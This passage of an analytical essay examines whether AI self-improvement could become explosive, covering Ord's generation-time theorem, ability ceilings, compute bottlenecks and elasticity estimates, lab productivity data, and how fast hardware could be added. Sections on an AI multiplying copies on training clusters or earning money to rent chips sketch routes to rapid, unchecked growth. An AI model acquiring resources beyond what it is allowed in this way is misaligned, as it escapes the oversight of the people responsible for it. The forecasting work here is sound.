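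*Why AI may not foom* objects that the reactor analogy doesn't show how long a round of self-improvement would take, and it gives a deliberately slow example. Suppose AI researchers work for 80 years and then build a system that does as much research as all of them together. At first, the system would add one year's worth of progress per year to the 80 already made, a gain of a little over 1%, so its software would take more than half a century to double in quality.

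The objection is fair, but the slow example assumes that each year of human research adds the same fixed amount. Measured algorithmic efficiency has instead grown by up to 2.5 times a year, and at that rate it doubles about every nine months. Some of that growth came from larger compute budgets, so an AI on fixed hardware might not match it. Even so, a doubling time of half a century looks much too long.

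Even Yudkowsky's "explosion" need not involve growth that becomes infinite in finite time. In a nuclear bomb, each round of fission is around 2.3 times as large as the last, and if that factor and the time between rounds stay fixed, the reaction grows exponentially. It stops when the material blows itself apart, but it is dangerous because it releases so much energy before then.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

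In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish a piece of research before the result can help with anything else. Ord shows that this makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

If an AI's ability, A, increases by A² in each round, then starting from 1 it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. The continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time counted in rounds, reaches infinity after one round, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. Stepwise growth is still far faster than any exponential. But ability is finite after any finite number of rounds, so if every round takes at least some minimum time, ability can't become infinite in a finite time.

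Rounds may also get shorter as the AI improves. Ord writes Tₙ for the generation time of the nth round, and proves that growth is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up without limit, so that ability eventually passes every finite level.

If each round of self-improvement adds a finite amount of ability, ability can grow without bound before a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then and their gains add up to infinity. Finitely many rounds would add only a finite amount, and so would infinitely many rounds whose gains have a finite total. If both conditions hold, ability passes every level before that date.

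An endless series of generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total time is infinite. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, starting from one month, the total is two months. Solomonoff's series has a finite total because his generation times also halve.

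The size of the gains hardly matters for the theorem. In one of Ord's examples, growth is singular even though the gains are only 1/n, because the generation times, 1/n^1.01, shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first round took a month and the AI started at level 1, infinitely many rounds would finish within about eight and a half years. But the AI would need over five years to reach level 100, and each round would by then have to last less than 10⁻³⁶ seconds. Ordinary exponential growth that doubles every four months would reach level 100 in less than half the time. Singular growth is therefore not physically realistic, and it is not necessarily the quickest way to a dangerous level.

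A period of faster-than-exponential growth needs neither of Ord's conditions. Suppose each round takes a month, and an AI gains 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. It would go from level 1 to about 67 in ten months and pass 100 in the eleventh. Growth could stop there and still have been faster than exponential up to that point. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would shrink towards zero, which Felten took as the mark of a literal singularity. But each round would still take a month, so ability would never become infinite.

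In the continuous model, growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular if the rate is A log A instead of a power of A. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Ord regards such growth as a narrow special case in that model, but as the default once rounds take time.

### What limits on power and bandwidth rule out

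Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when the limits of a data centre would prevent singular growth. They write ability as I and set an upper limit on how fast it can rise:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the most improvement work that the data centre can support at time t. It depends on whichever is scarcest: power and cooling, memory bandwidth, or the rate at which data can move in and out. The power limit is based on Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Φ(I) is how much an AI gains from each unit of that work when its ability is I.

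If power and bandwidth are capped, so is φ. Jafari and colleagues prove that growth then cannot be singular, provided Φ rises no faster than roughly in proportion to ability. If Φ rises faster, say as the square of ability, their theorem does not apply. In the equations, an AI with a fixed power supply could then reach infinite ability by getting more and more out of each joule.

A simpler argument shows that a real machine couldn't do this. A computer with N bits of memory can hold at most 2ᴺ different programs. If each program's ability has a finite score, one of those scores must be the highest, so ability on that machine has a maximum. The second step of the objection from finite hardware, that an AI rewriting its own code can make only finite gains, therefore doesn't need a theorem about power to be sound.

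Little about danger follows from either argument. Jafari and colleagues describe their tests as a way to "certify safety", but an AI that doubled its ability every day would pass, because exponential growth does not reach infinity in a finite time. That AI would still go from level 1 to level 100 within a week. Chen and colleagues cite the work to support the view that physical limits may prevent growth faster than exponential, but the theorem allows some such growth, since Φ can be as large as I log I.

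Testing for singular growth in practice is also difficult. Jafari and colleagues propose using records of power use, computing and benchmark scores to track how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability. The feedback measured now may later weaken or strengthen. He treats such measurements as limited evidence, and suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

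### Four phases and a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the prompts and tools around a model in seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and would soon run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. He therefore describes an intelligence explosion that might go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

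- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI systems do more and more of the work, so rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** AI systems do all the research, and rounds are as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but much steeper.
- **Phase 3:** Ability gets close to its ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

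The end of Phase 1 might delay things very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each round of research raises ability by 26%, so that three rounds roughly double it, and a round takes four months when people do the work. Twenty rounds would multiply ability by about 100 and take 80 months at the human pace. Now suppose AI makes each round 10% shorter than the one before. Twenty rounds would then take about 35 months. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into 40 months, and growth would be singular.

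If rounds can't get shorter than one month, the AI reaches that floor after 14 rounds and about 31 months, when its ability is 25 times the starting level. From then on, its ability doubles every three months, reaching roughly a hundredfold gain when the twentieth round ends at about 37 months. The floor rules out singular growth, but it delays the hundredfold gain by less than two months.

The phases are a plausible scenario rather than a prediction. They assume that each round improves the AI's ability by the same percentage until it nears its ceiling. If gains shrank early or the ceiling were low, growth might level off before Phase 2. Ord also warns that speeding up today's progress tenfold could be dangerous, even if growth kept the same shape.

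### A ceiling and a threshold

The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a system with harmful aims could do irreversible harm. Nobody knows where it lies, but an example can show how a ceiling on ability would affect how long reaching it takes. In this example, an AI starts at level 1, its level doubles every four months at first, and the threshold is level 100. With no ceiling, growth stays exponential, and the AI crosses the threshold after 26.6 months, or 2.2 years.

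The usual way to add a ceiling is the logistic equation, which Ord also uses:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and the term in brackets is the share of the room that is still left. When A is small compared with K, this term is close to 1, and growth is almost exponential. When A is half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and as A approaches K, growth stops. Solving the equation for the time to reach level 100 gives

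t = (1/k) × ln(100 × (K − 1)/(K − 100))

With a ceiling of 1,000, the AI crosses the threshold only about 18 days later than it would with no ceiling, because it is still growing at 90% of its original rate when it reaches level 100. A ceiling of 200 delays the crossing by about 4 months, and a ceiling of 90 prevents it. The height of a ceiling therefore makes little difference unless the ceiling is near or below the threshold.

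Unbounded growth can also be much less urgent than bounded growth. The AI with r = 0.5 in the first table would keep improving forever but take 8.7 years to reach level 100, while the AI with a ceiling of 200 would take about two and a half years.

These delays depend on when the slowdown starts. In a logistic curve it starts late, near the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, which biologists use to describe the growth of tumours, slows down from the beginning, because its growth rate depends on how many doublings are left:

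dA/dt = kA × (1 − ln A/ln K)

With a ceiling of 1,000, an AI at level 100 has grown through two of the three orders of magnitude available to it, so its growth rate has fallen to a third of the original. The table shows how much later the AI would cross the threshold on each curve.

| Ceiling | Delay with logistic growth | Delay with Gompertz growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 25 minutes | 6 months |
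| 10,000 | 2 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 17 months |
| 200 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 110 | 14 months | 6.6 years |
| 90 | Never crosses | Never crosses |

On the Gompertz curve, even a ceiling well above the threshold can give people valuable extra time, though only a ceiling at or below the threshold keeps the AI from crossing it. This curve is the most favourable case for the objection from finite hardware, and it is plausible, since research often gets harder well before it reaches any limit. But someone who relies on it needs evidence of an early slowdown, and the existence of a ceiling doesn't provide that.

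Forethought's estimates of how much software could still improve vary widely. If the threshold were two orders of magnitude of effective compute above the starting level, a ceiling at Forethought's central estimate of 12 orders of magnitude would delay the AI by less than a second on the logistic curve and by about two and a half months on the Gompertz curve. Under less favourable assumptions, Forethought's method gives a figure as low as two orders of magnitude. The ceiling would then be exactly at the threshold, and the AI would approach it without ever reaching it.

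## Scarce computing power as a brake on AI research

Jones's equation, with AI systems supplying the labour, models research as if it required only thought. AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no new hardware, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. A compute bottleneck is a limit on research speed that arises because extra researchers cannot replace the compute that experiments need. It could slow self-improvement long before the software approached any upper limit on its ability.

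### What the compute is for

Laboratories use research compute to test ideas, to train the models they release, and increasingly to run AI systems that help with the research. Testing ideas seems to use the most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of models it released.

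Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they need many experiments. They train one small model with the change and one without, and compare the two. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they have to test promising ideas again at larger sizes. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

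Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest training run and has another 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments. If testing an idea takes 1% as much compute as the largest run, the laboratory can run 100 tests a year, however many researchers it has. If 0.1% is enough, it can run 1,000. If the next model takes ten times as much compute to train and the budget for experiments stays the same, the number of tests it can run at 1% drops to ten a year.

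AI systems that do research also need the chips used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers. They are substitutes if one can largely replace the other, as with gas and electricity for heating a house. In AI research, labour can substitute for compute if better researchers design more informative tests, stop failing runs early, or learn more from small models. Labour and compute are complements if every important idea eventually needs a large test.

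The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ% more compute per worker. Economists often combine the two inputs in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the amount of research done per year, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour, whether human or AI. All three start at 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α).

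Suppose the weights are equal, so α is 1/2, and K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1/(1/2 + 1/(2L))

The same applies to a project that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments. Ten times as much labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth, so the project takes 55% as long as before. Unlimited labour cuts the thinking time to zero, but the experiments still take half the original time, so research can go at most twice as fast.

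For any σ below 1, the term with L vanishes as labour grows, so Y approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.8, the cap is 2⁴, or 16. There is no cap when σ is 1 or more. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour increases but compute stays fixed.

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
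| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No cap |

The caps also depend on the weight given to compute. With σ at 0.8, a weight of two-thirds lowers the cap from 16 to about 5, and a weight of one-third raises it to 81. The caps are also proportional to K, so a laboratory that moves half of its experiment chips to running AI researchers halves its cap.

A cap of 16 would still allow a year's research at the present pace to be done in 23 days. But on fixed compute, each further year's worth of research would bring smaller gains, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is now tripling every year, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If unlimited AI labour brought research up to the cap at once, the first tripling would take about six weeks, the second four months, the third a year and the fourth three years. The laboratory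 would make three years' gains in about 18 months before progress slowed sharply. With a cap of 2, the first tripling would take 11 months and the second nearly three years, so progress would barely speed up before it slowed.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they estimated σ from how much the companies' research compute per employee rose in response.

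In Whitfill and Wu's first version, the inputs to research are labour and raw compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the second version, compute matters only through the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate is then −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

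The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which leads to opposite answers depending on whether we look at the price of compute or the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Compute became cheaper, and a company that spends more of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper is probably using it to replace something else. But training runs grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' wages. If a company spends a larger share of its budget on an input as the price rises, it probably can't do without that input.

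The second estimate has a serious weakness: it assumes a constant ratio of research compute to training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in the data, so the estimate can't show how companies responded when that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason.

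The first estimate is also fragile. Better algorithms get more out of each dollar of compute, so compute has become cheaper than chip prices alone suggest. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price for this, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which is too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements. The difference might not matter much in practice for a long time, since a σ of 0.89 with equal weights gives a cap of nearly 300.

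A much lower value of σ for raw compute is hard to reconcile with how laboratories behave. The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so with σ at 0.5 and a fixed staff, unlimited compute could at most double the pace of research. Compute has grown faster than staff for years, so if σ were that low, each new batch of chips should have become less worth buying, yet companies have kept buying them. This argument doesn't apply to the version based on frontier-sized experiments, because the number of those has not grown in the same way.

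### The dispute over economists' estimates

Lacking a good estimate of σ for AI research, some researchers at Epoch AI cited a study by Oberfield and Raval, which put it at 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency improved even tenfold.

Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. He was unsure how they had reached the tenfold figure, but calculated that with equal weights, a σ of about 0.7 would cap the pace of progress at about six times today's. He had heard that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between just under 2 times and about 100 times today's pace.

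Davidson doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure short-term effects, before companies have had time to reorganise. Over longer periods, σ seems to be close to 1. Jones has suggested that this is because companies eventually invent methods that make good use of whatever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might do so within days or weeks.

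The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median answer was six times. This is a guess by a few people, but the quality of ideas probably matters more in research than in a factory.

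Researchers also disagree about whether better software relieves the shortage. Davidson argues that it does, because researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that software progress elsewhere may not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. In that case, a model in which only thinking drives progress overstates the chance of a software singularity. If useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, more efficient algorithms don't help, because researchers will also use them to improve the largest model.

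Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

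Some of Davidson's other arguments are less convincing. He finds a cap below 10 implausible because he thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could improve every part of the process. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, but it assumes an answer to the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low cap. He also mentions that, with infinitely many AI researchers, some could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running experiments. But those researchers would run on chips and use far more compute than the experiments they replaced.

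Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which implies a cap of at least 32. He argues that scarce compute would then make little difference early on, while AI labour was up to 1,000 times the human contribution. At 1,000 times, the formula gives research 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. The difference is substantial, but even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

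### Growth can fade even without a cap

A σ of 1 or more removes the cap on research speed, but it does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. In Jones's equation, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu work out when growth would be singular if compute stayed fixed and AI systems did the research:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the model without compute.
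- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − α) × λ must be greater than β, so only labour's share of research counts.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 when σ is above 1. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. The training efficiency of language models in general improved about threefold a year. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute made up two-thirds of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the growth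 in effort gives a ratio of about 0.96.

Estimates based on the number of published papers are higher, with central values above 1, but they are very uncertain. If σ is 1 and compute stays fixed, only labour's third of research effort can grow, which divides every estimate by three and puts them all below 1. The estimate from OpenAI's data falls to about 0.32, and progress would fade well before a singularity.

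These ratios may be too low. Companies borrow ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in the companies. If so, total research effort grew less than it did in the OpenAI data, and each unit of it achieved more. The model also leaves out gains in intelligence, even though Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. They say that including these gains could change the results greatly, but they are not sure in which direction.

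The equations can also overestimate the speed of research. They set no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so they predict that a sudden, large increase in AI labour would produce enormous progress almost at once. In practice, generation time would limit the pace even with plenty of chips.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that this approach is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. Experiments in the next year or two would use AI systems that probably cannot do all of AI research by themselves. Those systems might soon run out of useful ideas even if a later system, able to do all the work, would not. Testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale would also require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

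### The condition for self-sustaining growth

Cunningham and colleagues (the lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR) try to avoid choosing a production function. They argue that AI progress will accelerate by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index
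- the number of points that capability rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the gain in capability at 6.5 points, so their threshold is that one more point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that a point currently increases it by 9%. This assumes that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive while its models gained 16 points, since sixteen gains of 9% multiply to about four. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

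A shortage of compute would reduce the effect of capability on research effort. In one version of the model, this effect equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares the value of better AI researchers with that of more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that number at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the top of this range, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to meet the 15% threshold. If experiments took two-thirds of the budget, leaving at most a third for running AI researchers, the effect could not exceed 10%.

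This calculation supports the sceptics, but it rests on weak data. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 combines results from two studies and is out of date. Budgets can also change quickly, as the 100-fold rise at OpenAI shows. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, and they ask companies to publish the figures.

Even if the condition held for a while, growth might speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI research reduces the compute needed for only one of them. Even when that step needs almost no compute, the other still takes half the original total, so overall efficiency can at most double. AI systems will probably find it easiest to improve the steps where a program can quickly check the result. They could therefore make rapid progress on those steps and then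 stall until they learned to improve the rest.

A lack of compute for training could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a laboratory has enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some major advances help far more at large scale suggests that this is at least partly true in practice. But the finding may also reflect what researchers were looking for. While training budgets were growing quickly, they had good reason to seek methods that worked well on ever larger machines and little reason to seek the best method for a machine of fixed size. AI researchers with no prospect of more chips would have different priorities.

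### What the laboratories have measured

Most evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic also points to CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

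None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. An earlier METR study measured the work of experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools had made them slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the study is a reason to be cautious about people's estimates of their own productivity.

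The gains so far have also exposed a bottleneck unrelated to chips. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so quickly that the time people take to review it has become the main constraint. When one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part increasingly sets the pace, a pattern engineers know as Amdahl's law. Better AI could relieve this constraint by reviewing code reliably, but it could not relieve a chip shortage so directly.

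In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could do all the research by itself and still have to wait for experiments.

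According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to slow progress, because the trends show no sign of flattening so far. But a compute bottleneck might not be visible yet. If AI has made research labour four times as productive, the CES formula with equal weights implies that research is going 1.6 times as fast with σ at 0.5, and 2.3 times as fast with σ at 2. Current measurements are too rough to distinguish these cases, even though unlimited labour would at most double research speed in the first and could raise it without limit in the second.

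## Ways to add hardware and how long they take

A shortage of chips holds back AI research only while the supply of chips stays the same. A program can use more hardware than the machine it started on, and there are several ways to add it. Starting extra copies on existing computers takes minutes, while building chip factories and power stations takes years.

### Copies on existing computers

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has a cluster that can run a great many copies. This is an example of a hardware overhang, which exists when a new AI system needs only a small part of the hardware already available. The spare hardware could also run one copy faster or give it longer to work on each problem.

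Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training a model over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster then performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion parameters that produces 100 tokens a second therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the cluster could run about 58,000 copies at once. Each would write around 30 times as fast as a person speaks.

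The number of copies the training cluster can run depends on the amount of training data, not directly on the size of the model. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, so the cluster can generate tokens three times as fast as it processed them in training. In the example, it processed 17 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 1.9 million a second. It could then generate 5.8 million a second, enough for 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each.

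Memory reduces this number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it about 42 times a second. If the model's weights take up a terabyte, 16 H100s have 280 gigabytes left over. Each copy of the model also needs memory for the text it has read and written so far. If that takes 20 gigabytes per copy, 14 copies fit. They can share the weights, so that one pass through the memory produces one token for each copy, but each copy can write at most about 42 tokens a second.

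If the cluster's H100s ran at 40% of their peak rate during training, the cluster has about 29,000 of them, enough to run about 25,000 copies at the slower speed. Together these copies would produce 1.1 million tokens a second, less than a fifth of the first estimate, and would use only about 7% of the chips' peak rate. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, therefore calculates the compute for running AI researchers from memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, instead of from their peak arithmetic rate.

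Even the lower number would have surprised J. Storrs Hall. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he gave scarce hardware as one reason not to fear a sudden takeoff. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI. Other people were already using these machines, and each would support only one mind of roughly normal human intelligence. He also thought that open-ended self-improvement would need a community of AIs as able as research scientists. A company that trained one such AI today could run the whole community on the cluster it used for training.

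But the overhang allows only one increase. Once copies fill the cluster, the company needs more hardware or more efficient software to run more. The copies also take chips away from paying customers and from experiments.

### Renting and buying more

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. Another Epoch AI estimate is that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so other organizations had most of the world's AI compute.

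Renting an idle computer can take minutes, but many computers are already in use. A company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could increase its computing power about tenfold at most by renting all the others in the world, and prices would rise steeply long before then.

After that, growth depends on how fast manufacturers produce new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate, it takes two and a half years to increase tenfold. A single supplier can grow faster for a while. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was more powerful.

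### Hall's case for getting a job

Hall argued in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay, that an AI would do better to earn money and buy hardware than to redesign itself. He estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked on the science of intelligence, and assumed that they improved it as fast as Moore's law improved chips, or about 60% a year. An AI of human ability that joined them would add a thirty-thousandth of that, or 0.002% a year. If it worked as an accountant instead, it could spend its salary on computers that improved by 60% a year without its help.

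Hall argues that an AI would always do better to buy chips from Intel than to compete with it, even if the AI became better at chip design, because chip companies would improve just as quickly. He calculated that this would hold even if a hundredth as many researchers could sustain Moore's law.

He also proposed an upper limit on growth. In his scenario, 30,000 equally able AIs replace all 30,000 researchers, and the researchers' salaries are used to rent servers. Hardware gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law and software improves equally fast, so the AI workforce grows about 3.3-fold a year and is equivalent to 5 billion people after ten years.

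Hall is right that buying chips is usually quicker than learning to make them. But his calculation for a single AI assumes it contributes as much as one person, and a laboratory that could run 25,000 copies would almost double his research community of 30,000 at once. His upper limit is also too low on his own assumptions, because it keeps the growth rate constant while the workforce grows more than 100,000-fold. If 30,000 researchers can sustain Moore's law, billions should be able to exceed it, unless ideas become much harder to find or something other than labour limits research.

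Some of his evidence is also out of date. He reasoned that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have tools that made them drastically more productive. They had no such tools in 2009, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

An AI could add hardware quickly by earning money and spending it on chips. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs one copy of the AI, which earns $20 an hour. Each hour of work would then pay for ten hours of chip time, so the number of copies could grow tenfold almost as soon as customers paid. Wages for that work would soon fall and chip rents would rise, but the AI could have rented a lot of hardware by then.

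### Better chips

Forethought describes two feedback loops that run through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which run more capable AI systems, which design still better chips. This loop includes the research and design work of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

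In early 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips getting 1.35 times better and their number growing 1.65-fold. The forecast implies about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate of sales. If AI made chip designs improve three times as fast and nothing else changed, chips would get about 2.5 times better each year, and total compute would grow about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase in compute would then take 20 months instead of almost three years.

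AlphaEvolve has already made a small contribution of this sort. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them from the design of an upcoming TPU. But a new design doesn't improve chips that are already installed. Engineers have to check the design carefully, because a mistake can cause months of delay. A factory then takes about three months to process a silicon wafer for the most advanced chips, and putting the finished chips into operation takes another three. Even if an AI completed a design in an afternoon, it would take at least half a year to have any effect.

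### New factories and power stations

TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Other kinds of factory can be built faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that, with unlimited funding, a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Chip factories would probably take longer than these examples because they need clean rooms and far greater precision.

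Urgency can speed up production only to a limited extent. Denain and Rivière studied how production responded to sudden surges in demand, such as those for tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, but it took four years even with enormous government spending. Demand for AI chips is already surging, so a further emergency might speed up their production less.

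Memory could run short even if processors are available, and without it the extra processors would be of little use for running copies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and in October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

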